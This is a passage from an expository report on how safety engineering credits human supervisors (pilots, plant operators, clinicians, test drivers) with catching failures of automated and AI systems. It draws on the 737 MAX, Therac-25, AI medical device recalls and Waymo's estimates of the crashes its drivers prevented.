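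The objectives are tasks such as tracing each piece of code to a requirement. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at Level A the developers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Meeting a level's objectives doesn't certify a failure rate, since testing can't demonstrate the lowest rates.

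Analysts account for the pilot's response when they rate a fault's severity. Suppose a fault pushes an aircraft's nose down. The fault is catastrophic if nobody corrects it, because the aircraft crashes, but an analyst who assumes that the pilot will correct it at once may rate it only as major, because it then adds just a few minutes of work. The lower rating raises the acceptable frequency of the fault by a factor of 10,000 and allows the software to drop from Level A to Level C. It also allows the design to depend on a single sensor, which US rules forbid if one failure could then cause a catastrophe. Pilots would have to mishandle no more than one such fault in 10,000 for the aircraft to be as safe as the catastrophic rating would have required.

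Regulators make similar trade-offs when they approve new operations. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, notes that lower design assurance may be acceptable if pilots are expected to make up for it. For example, pilots may check the aircraft's position on a map before take-off instead of relying on equipment that updates the position automatically.

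Industrial plants use safety integrity levels (SILs), which come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100. Each higher level, up to SIL 4, is ten times stricter and requires more rigorous design and testing. Here too, counting on an operator's response can lower the level the equipment has to reach.

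### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had analysed its hazards after two crashes killed 346 people. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

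1. A pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted, and either of two sensors reported an angle of attack above a threshold.
2. MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the adjustable horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.
4. If the reported angle was still high five seconds after the pilot used the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

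A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore set off the cycle again and again.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might move the stabilizer when it shouldn't, and rated this hazard "major" in normal flight. For this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, take "immediate" action to counter it, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. The procedure included using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, then adjusting the stabilizer by hand. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. The NTSB does not define "immediate" in seconds.

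Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as MCAS would, and the pilots felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off several warnings. The test therefore showed how pilots reacted to a moving stabilizer without the confusion those warnings would cause on a real flight.

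Three crews then faced the real failure. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from take-off to the end of the flight, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned off the motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew to their destination with manual trim. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude disagreements and a third warning light.

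The aircraft's next flight had the same sensor error and a different crew. The crew countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Within ten days, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the failure and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same failure when their left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about three seconds after it ended. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest they later turned the motor back on.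 MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Three flights are a tiny sample, and other crews may have handled the same failure without anyone recording it. But even if a hundred other crews had done so, two losses in 103 flights would be a miss rate of about 2%, nearly 200 times the one in 10,000 that the catastrophic rating would have required.

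The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX with every alert that a failure could produce, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed.
- Manufacturers of other large passenger aircraft should do the same.
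- The FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- With human-factors experts, it should develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses.
- It should then write those methods into its rules and guidance.
- It should set design standards for tools that help pilots see which failure matters most.
- It should require those tools on aircraft.

A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no methods were available to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design.

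The 737 MAX crashes were failures of design-time assurance. The design relied on the pilots as the last layer of protection, but their response had not been tested under the conditions in which they would have to act. A better design needed much less from them. Air101 (2019) reports that Boeing's revised software would compare both sensors and keep MCAS from operating if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more. The differences on all three flights were far larger.

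Regulators and manufacturers have since paid more attention to these assumptions. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance, carries out Congress's instruction to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times to them. The *737MAX HF Report* (2023) from GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, includes pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among its main topics.

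### Qantas Flight 72

Even good supervision can come too late. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received many warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, the flight computers abruptly pushed the nose down.

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the dive to a flaw in how the computers handled the angle of attack. They compared readings from all three units. If one of the two main readings suddenly strayed from the others, the computers ignored it for 1.2 seconds and used a remembered value. This worked for almost any error, but not for repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus had used peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests when it developed the system in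 the early 1990s, but none found the flaw.

The command to dive lasted less than two seconds, but the dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The crew brought the aircraft back to 37,000 feet, but a second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first. They diverted to Learmonth and landed 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB calls their response timely and appropriate.

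The crew deserve credit for landing safely and getting injured people medical help quickly. They may not have prevented a crash, because the ATSB considers it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse. No realistic amount of pilot training would have prevented the first dive. At least 60 seated passengers had their seat belts unfastened, and wearing them would have prevented many of the injuries. Airbus later removed the flaw by redesigning the software.

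The ATSB rates the event as "hazardous" and finds its frequency acceptable, at one case in more than 28 million flight hours against a limit of one in 10 million for hazardous failures. That rate is consistent with the limit, but one event isn't enough to show that the aircraft met it, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 1.7 in 10 million hours. The aircraft may have met the requirement even with the flaw, in which case more design work might have seemed unnecessary before the event.

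### Catches on ordinary flights

Crews deal with malfunctions all the time, so these two cases should not be taken to show that pilots seldom rescue a failing system. In the PARC/CAST report, the 20% figure for normal flights comes from trained observers' records of 9,155 flights around the world. A malfunction posed a threat on about 1,800 of them. Malfunctions also played a part in more than half of the 20 major incidents the group examined, but in only 15% of the 26 accidents.

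Malfunctions were slightly less common in the accidents than on normal flights. They should have been far more common if crews usually handled them badly. However, 15% of the 26 accidents is only four, and the group chose accidents that involved control of the flight path. The figures are good evidence that crews routinely handle malfunctions, but they don't measure how often crews catch dangerous ones.

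Accident records leave out most of these catches because investigations normally begin only after something has gone badly wrong. Voluntary reports help, but they can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many crews don't report. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found very few sources of data on what pilots do right. Even the successful Lion Air flight is well documented largely because the aircraft crashed on its next trip and investigators read the recorder.

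Operators sometimes do much more than follow a checklist. In January 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power shortly before landing at Heathrow, a situation no crew had faced before. The pilots kept the aircraft under control, and it hit the ground with its wings level.

The report also found weaknesses that fit Bainbridge's argument about fading skills. Errors in manual flying played a part in more than 60% of the accidents, and in more than half of the accidents, pilots had lost track of what the automation was doing. Interviewees worried that failures without a checklist might be becoming more common as aircraft systems grow more interconnected. Credit for pilots' responses is therefore easiest to defend when they have practised for a failure and can recognise it. The 737 MAX crews had a procedure, but the warnings that accompanied the failure made it hard to see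 that the procedure applied.

### How process plants limit the credit

Process plants explicitly limit how much risk reduction they credit to an operator. Their engineers use layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each protective layer fails. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex to IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. To count, a layer must cut the risk at least tenfold, work independently of the others, be dependable, and allow regular checks that it still works.

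The annex gives typical failure probabilities of 10% for an operator responding to an alarm, 1% for a trained person who is not under stress, and 50% to 100% for a person under stress. An alarm that warns of an explosion is likely to cause stress, so the 1% figure probably does not apply to an operator responding to one.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after an overfilled petrol tank led to the 2005 Buncefield explosion, applies these rules to tanks. If the alarm runs through the plant's ordinary control system, the operator's response can reduce the estimated risk by a factor of ten at most. This reduction can be counted only if the correct response is written down and well practised, someone is always there to carry it out, the alarm stands out from any others, and there is enough time to stop the flow.

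The alarm and the response must be independent of whatever went wrong. If a tank's gauge sticks, the analyst gives no credit for an alarm that depends on the same gauge. If an operator forgot to stop filling the tank, the analyst may not be able to count on the same operator to answer the alarm that follows. The insurer's clerk would get little or no credit under these rules, because nobody had written down what a wrong deletion request looks like or practised refusing one.

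The guidance also says that companies should test people much as they test equipment. In one example, a company timed its staff in emergency exercises and allowed them ten minutes to stop the flow into any tank. The fuel in one tank could rise about 40 centimetres in that time, so the company set the alarm 40 centimetres below the level at which the tank would overfill. Boeing, by contrast, chose a design that required a quick response and assumed in its analysis that pilots would give one.

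### A worked example

Suppose the level control on a fuel tank fails once in ten years and would cause an overflow if nothing else intervened. The company will accept one overflow in 50,000 years. An operator answers an independent alarm, and an automatic shutdown acts if the operator doesn't. The analyst needs to know how reliable the shutdown must be:

highest acceptable failure probability = acceptable overflows per year / (control failures per year × operator's miss rate)

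With a miss rate of 10%, this is 0.00002 / (0.1 × 0.1), or 0.002.

| Credit for the operator | Demands on the shutdown | Shutdown may fail | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 1 alarm in 10 | 1 in 100 years | 1 time in 500 | SIL 2 |
| None | 1 in 10 years | 1 time in 5,000 | SIL 3 |

Counting on the operator lets the company build the shutdown to one integrity level lower, which can save a lot of design and testing. But if an operator under stress missed half the alarms, a tank with the SIL 2 shutdown would overflow once in 10,000 years, five times as often as the company accepts. If the operator never responded, it would overflow at ten times the accepted rate.

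Because of the cap, wrongly counting on an operator makes the true risk at most ten times the estimate, provided the rest of the analysis is right. In the aviation example, where credit for the pilot moved a failure from catastrophic to major, the same mistake could make the risk 10,000 times too high. Pilots do deserve more credit than most operators, because they are always at the controls and train in simulators, but it is hard to see how those advantages could justify a thousand times as much.

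Some companies give no credit for human responses, according to *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), partly because error rates are so hard to estimate and measure. Giving no credit is safer when nobody has tested the response, but it can lead a company to buy equipment it doesn't need. As a middle course, *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that compares the time available with the time an operator needs to decide and act, to check whether a tenfold credit is justified.

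### What a reviewer should ask

When a safety analysis relies on a person's response to a failure, a reviewer should ask whether ordinary operators have demonstrated that response in a realistic trial. Test pilots and the engineers who built the system don't count as ordinary operators. The operators shouldn't know which failure is coming, and the trial should include their usual workload and every alarm the failure would set off. The operators also have to finish the response in the time available.

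The more credit designers take for an operator's response, the more trials they need to support it. By the 3/*n* rule, about 30 independent trials without a miss support a miss rate below one in ten. An aircraft manufacturer can test 30 crews in a simulator, and a plant can build up a similar number of trials through regular drills. Supporting a miss rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials, which hardly anyone will run. If a design depends on a rate that low, the designers should assume a much higher one and make up the difference with a second sensor, an automatic shutdown or a stricter software level.

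## Deciding what to prove before sale: medical devices

Makers of medical devices also count on people, usually doctors and nurses, to deal with failures that testing didn't reveal. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how much evidence a maker must produce before selling a device. After the device is on sale, the FDA relies on reports from hospitals, patients and manufacturers to find problems that the evidence didn't reveal.

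### How a device reaches American patients

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely decides the route to market.

| Route | Typical device | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale |
| De novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | The usual rules for its risk class are enough to make it safe and effective |
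| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most through 510(k) clearance. This route doesn't require the maker to run a trial on patients, so a device's first test in everyday practice may come after sale.

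Once a device is on sale, its maker must report adverse events to the FDA. If the device is defective or a risk to health, the maker may have to recall it. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies start nearly all recalls voluntarily, and that a recall can remove a product or just correct it. A software update can therefore be a recall.

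The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. That suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months. Changes often require a new submission, but since 2022 the law has let the FDA approve some of them in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. The maker of a program that looks for fractures might commit to releasing a retrained version only if it finds 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of 2,000 X-rays. The FDA would then review the test once instead of reviewing each new version. This saves a lot of work, but a new version could go on sale with a fault that the test doesn't cover.

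Some software is exempt from this system because a person is supposed to check it. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets certain criteria, one of which is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This resembles the credit that aircraft designers take for a pilot's response. The criterion requires only that professionals *can* review the advice, and the trial with 1,053 software testers showed that people may seldom use such an opportunity. *FDA loosens the reins*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, reports that FDA guidance updated in January 2026 lets makers sell more digital health products without FDA review.

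The rules for generative AI are unsettled. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper that covers both evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA plans to finalise that guidance, and to draft guidance on generative AI, in the year starting October 2026.

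### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed only 11, but between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government files.

The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the machine was set up wrongly. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It gave, without justification, a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy. AECL's quality assurance manager once told users that the software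 had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if all those hours had been realistic and free of failures, the 3/*n* rule would support only a claim of less than one failure in 900 hours.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and quickly completed the rest of the form. The program had already read the first entry and missed the correction. One part of the machine could then be set for X-rays while another was set for electrons, and the software did not check that the two matched. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second.

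The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that showed far too small a dose. The operator pressed "P" for "proceed", and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later.

Every step of the operator's supervision had failed or was impossible. She couldn't see or hear the patient because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She couldn't recognise the danger because the manual didn't explain the error code. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, according to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the 1993 article. Stops were common and usually harmless, with about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days at another clinic, and her training had left her believing that an overdose was virtually impossible. Nobody could have reacted in time to prevent the first overdose,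 though an alert operator could have prevented the second.

By overstating what design-time assurance had achieved, AECL also made hospital staff less likely to suspect and catch overdoses. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, asked whether the machine could have caused a patient's burns, AECL replied that it could not and enclosed two pages of technical reasons. The clinic's physicist later wrote that staff had ruled out an overdose partly because AECL had told them that recent modifications made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

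People eventually found the fault. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, couldn't reproduce the malfunction and said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into use, and four days later it fatally overdosed a second patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to retrace what she had typed. They found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the form quickly, as a practised operator would. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will, and AECL could reproduce it only after he explained that the edits had to be quick.

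The Therac-20 contained the same bug. Leveson and Turner report that at the University of Chicago, new students who edited the form in unusual ways sometimes blew the machine's fuses three times a week. The hardware interlocks kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance. The two machines allow an unusually direct comparison of hardware and operators as the last layer of protection against the same software fault, and the hardware did far better. But the interlocks also hid the bug, because for years nobody investigated why the fuses blew. A thorough investigation might have exposed the fault before AECL sold a machine without the interlocks.

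The case also shows the risk of approving a device because it resembles an older one. The Therac-25 reused software from a machine with a good safety record, but that record depended partly on hardware that the new machine lacked. After the accidents, a new *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* called for ten hardware changes, most significantly interlocks. This fits ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, which ranks safer design and protective measures ahead of warnings. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that still exist.

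### Infusion pumps: from field reports to safety cases

Infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. FDA's *Infusion Pumps* counts about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them from 2005 to 2009. An FDA press release says the reports included more than 500 deaths and that software defects were among the most common problems. Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in the same period, and 14 of those recalls were in the most serious category, for products with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death.

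These figures don't provide a failure rate, because reporting is incomplete and a report doesn't prove that the pump caused the harm. The reports were still useful because they showed the same problems in pumps from several manufacturers. FDA's *White Paper Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* concludes that many of these problems seemed to come from deficiencies in design and engineering. The FDA had mostly dealt with failures one at a time and judged that this approach wasn't working.

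The FDA responded by asking for more evidence before sale. According to the Federal Register (2014) notice of the new guidance, makers could have corrected many of the problems during design validation and verification. The guidance recommends that makers submit a safety case with each new or changed infusion pump.

Suppose a pump sometimes registers one key press as two, so a nurse who enters 5 millilitres an hour gets 55. A test report might show only that the keypad passed 10,000 presses. In a safety case, the maker would have to argue that a keypad error won't cause a dangerous dose. The maker might support this with tests on worn keypads, a limit on the rate for each drug, and a screen where the nurse confirms the rate. A reviewer can then see how much of the argument depends on the nurse and ask whether anyone has tested the confirmation step with busy nurses on a ward.

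Turning the field reports into a requirement for designers took a long time. The FDA published the draft guidance in April 2010 and the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014. Anyone who plans to release a product early and learn from its failures should expect some delay before the lessons reach the next design, while patients keep using the existing one.

### What recalls reveal about AI devices

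Three recent studies use recalls to look for weaknesses in how makers test AI devices. Recall data has the selection problem common to incident records. The number of recalls also doesn't measure harm, since some recalls correct minor problems.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. This share is probably inflated, because many of the devices were new and could only have had early recalls. The study's survival analysis accounts for this by following each device only for as long as it had been on sale.

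| Time since clearance | Devices recalled for the first time | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 3.1% | about 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 1.7% | about 0.9% |

The rate in the first year is still about twice the rate in each of the next two years. This is a good reason to concentrate supervision then, and it suggests that more realistic testing before sale could find some of the faults. Part of the difference may come from users examining new products more closely.

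Devices with no reported clinical validation also had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for factors such as the type of manufacturer and the medical specialty. Lee and colleagues could check only validation reported in public summaries, and they may have missed software fixes that makers didn't label as recalls.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them.

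| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but the difference was much smaller after adjustment. Devices whose study information was missing had an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that their recall rate at any given time was an estimated 39% higher than that of similar devices with a study. The 95% interval, from 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. The model's estimated chance of a recall within a year is 4.9% for a typical device with no study and 3.7% for the same device with one.

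One reason for the smaller difference is that the groups contain different kinds of device. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software. The statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero to avoid false findings when there are few recalls. Finally, the model adjusts for problems that users and makers reported after sale. If skipping a clinical study leads to more of those problems, and they lead to recalls, the adjustment removes part of the effect of skipping the study.

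The two studies cover many of the same devices, so neither independently confirms the other. Together they make it plausible that clinical studies reduce recalls, but they don't show by how much. Careful companies may simply be more likely both to run clinical studies and to make good products.

### Design faults or use errors?

The second and third studies seem to disagree about what leads to recalls. Chen and colleagues examined the causes recorded for 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design accounted for 68 and use error for only two, while 37 were still under investigation. Ren and colleagues conclude that problems with use most often triggered recalls. A manager who read only Chen's study would put nearly all the safety effort into software engineering, while one who read only Ren's might put it into training.

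But the two studies count different things. Chen and colleagues count the official cause of each recall, which comes mainly from the manufacturer's investigation. Ren and colleagues count devices that had a given kind of problem reported, either in an American adverse event report or in a safety notice from a European regulator's website. They found reports of usage problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, software problems for 11 and wrong or unexpected output for 10. A reported usage problem may be unrelated to the device's recall, so these figures don't show that usage problems caused the recalls.

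Both descriptions can also be right about the same event. Suppose a scan viewer shows the previous patient's images for two seconds after a doctor opens a new file, and a hurried doctor reads the wrong scan. The hospital might report a usage problem, while the manufacturer fixes the display and records a software design fault. Recalls are also more likely to be attributed to design than to use, because a company can recall only its products.

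The low count of use errors therefore means only that manufacturers rarely give use error as the cause of a recall. It doesn't measure how often clinicians make mistakes with AI devices, or how many of the software's mistakes they catch. Both studies probably support testing the software before sale with the people who will use it, because a test of the software alone may never reveal a fault in how the two work together.

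Some of that testing should also cover updates. Eleven of the 162 recalls had causes related to changes, such as a change in the software or supplier.

### Too many alarms

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. Staff who hear too many false or unimportant alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

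Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in a San Francisco hospital's adult intensive care units for 31 days. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, about one every eight minutes. The team checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false. The burden of false alarms becomes clear only when one nurse has to answer all of them. A designer who looks at each alarm separately may find every one reasonable, since a false alarm seems much less harmful than a missed cardiac arrest.

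Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at work in a children's hospital and measured how quickly they responded to alarms. On the ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms required no action. Nurses took longer to respond when there had been more of these alarms in the previous two hours. Busy periods may produce both more alarms and slower nurses, so the study doesn't prove that the alarms caused the delay. But the result fits what the Therac-25 operator described.

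The limits that trigger an alarm are design decisions, and changing them can be cheap. Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that a cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center cut its audible alarms by 89%, mainly by changing default settings and silencing alarms that staff didn't need to act on. A hospital that wants better supervision might do well to spend some money on adjusting its monitors before hiring more people to listen to them.

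### When the machine gives wrong advice

AI that reads medical images presents a different problem because its suggestions may influence what radiologists conclude, even though they are looking at the images themselves. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

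| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These results are strong evidence of automation bias, and they make it hard to defend a safety case that assumes radiologists would catch most of the software's errors. However, the study used made-up suggestions, and the wrong ones may have fallen on harder images. It also wasn't designed to show whether radiologists find more cancers with real AI than without it.

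Yu and colleagues (2024) later studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that years of experience didn't reliably predict who would benefit from AI help. Wrong AI predictions made the radiologists' performance worse. A hospital therefore can't assume that giving the software to its senior staff will guard against the software's errors.

### Trialling people and software together

A Swedish trial tested the combination by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the images, two read those with the highest scores, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

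Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, which reduced the share missed by about a quarter without increasing false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

These results are consistent with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Radiologists may still follow wrong advice, but if the software is usually right and draws attention to cancers they would have overlooked, the pair can do better overall. Measuring only the software's accuracy or only the radiologists' susceptibility to bad advice would not have shown this. The trial also tested a particular division of labour, in which software decides how much human attention each image gets, so a hospital that used the same software differently couldn't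 assume the same result.

Even a trial this large leaves rarer outcomes uncertain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often more dangerous, were 12% less common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as the trial had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction of that size.

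Waiting for a joint trial can also delay diagnoses. In a screening programme whose participants have 1,000 cancers a year, the AI arrangement would find about 67 more of them at screening, so a two-year wait would mean finding about 134 cancers later than necessary. But nobody knew that before the trial, and half of its participants got the new method while it ran. If the AI had made screening worse, a rapid national launch would have harmed far more people than the trial would have, and there would have been no comparison group to reveal the harm.

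A joint trial seems most worthwhile when a wrong output could cause serious harm, the maker expects a clinician to catch it, and the outcome is common enough to measure. The maker could first run a cheaper test in which a few dozen clinicians read cases with planted errors, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, to see whether they can correct the software at all. If they can't, the maker should change the screen or the division of work before paying for a large trial.

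A maker can't realistically repeat a trial of 106,000 people after every software update. It could instead run each new version on stored images from the trial, repeat the small reading experiment if the advice or its presentation has changed, and watch detection rates closely for the first few months. The maker could sensibly commit to these checks in a change control plan, so the FDA can judge before the first sale whether they are good enough.

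## Taking the driver out of the car: autonomous vehicles

When a hospital adopts AI software, a clinician usually stays in charge, but a company developing autonomous vehicles plans to remove the human supervisor. During road tests, a trained driver sits behind the wheel and corrects the software's mistakes. Without the driver, the software will have to avoid the crashes that the driver used to prevent. The company therefore needs to estimate how many crashes the driver prevented, which is difficult because they never happened.

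### From simulation to an empty driver's seat

Developers usually go through four stages, and they keep using the early ones after they reach the later ones.

| Stage | What it adds | What the developer should show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of versions of a dangerous situation, with nobody at risk | The software copes with the hazards of the planned area, including people who break the rules |
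| Test track | Real brakes and sensors, with dummies as pedestrians | The car behaves as the simulator predicted, and a driver can always take over quickly |
| Public roads with a driver on board | Situations that nobody thought to simulate | The software would have been safe enough without the driver's help |
| Driverless service with remote assistance | Evidence about the software by itself | Before each expansion, the software can handle the new city or type of road |

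The conditions in the last column are sensible, but they are not legal requirements. In 2019 the NTSB found that the United States had no federal safety standards for automated driving, and that Arizona, a popular state for road tests, had no safety-focused process for approving those tests. Companies largely set their own criteria. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, expands through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads.

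The third condition is the hardest to check. A test fleet with few crashes may have good software, good drivers or both.

### Estimating the crashes that drivers prevented

Waymo tried to separate the two. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall, Daniel and colleagues examined what would probably have happened if the company's test drivers had not taken over. Their method has four steps:

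1. Start the software in a simulator with the car's position, speed and sensor data at the moment of the takeover, and let it drive for the next few seconds.
2. Check whether the simulated car overlaps the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it does, simulate how that person would have reacted. For example, if the software would have slowed down, the driver behind would probably have braked too.
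4. If the two still touch, estimate the likely injuries from the speed and angle of the impact.

In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a test driver on board. They had 19 real contacts with other road users, including very minor ones. Simulations added 27 contacts that the drivers had prevented. On these figures, the drivers caught 27 out of 46, or 59%. The software alone would have had a contact about every 133,000 miles, compared with every 321,000 miles with the drivers. Counting only the real contacts would therefore have made the software look more than twice as safe as it was.

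Drivers caught some types of collision more often than others. Of 16 rear-end collisions, 14 actually happened, and in all 14 another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind. A driver waiting at a red light can do little to prevent that. Of 15 angled collisions, in which one vehicle turns or drives across another's path, 14 were simulated because the driver had prevented the collision or made it less severe.

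The number of takeovers alone would have been a poor guide, because drivers took over for all sorts of reasons and more than 99.9% of takeovers prevented no contact. Takeovers prevented 27 contacts, which implies that there were more than 27,000 takeovers in total.

Drivers are also an expensive way to prevent minor crashes. At an average of 20 miles an hour, driving 6.1 million miles takes 305,000 hours, or about 11,300 hours for each contact prevented. At $30 an hour, each prevented contact costs about $340,000, and more than half of the simulated contacts would probably have injured nobody. The drivers' work is easier to justify as a source of information. Waymo adds each takeover to a library of scenarios and tests later software versions on them, so supervision during this stage improves design-time assurance.

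The 59% is an estimate from simulations that could be wrong in either direction, because nobody can know exactly how another road user would have reacted. Waymo built the models itself and keeps them private. Its drivers also had good records and special training, and the company watched them for drowsiness, so other companies' drivers may not do as well.

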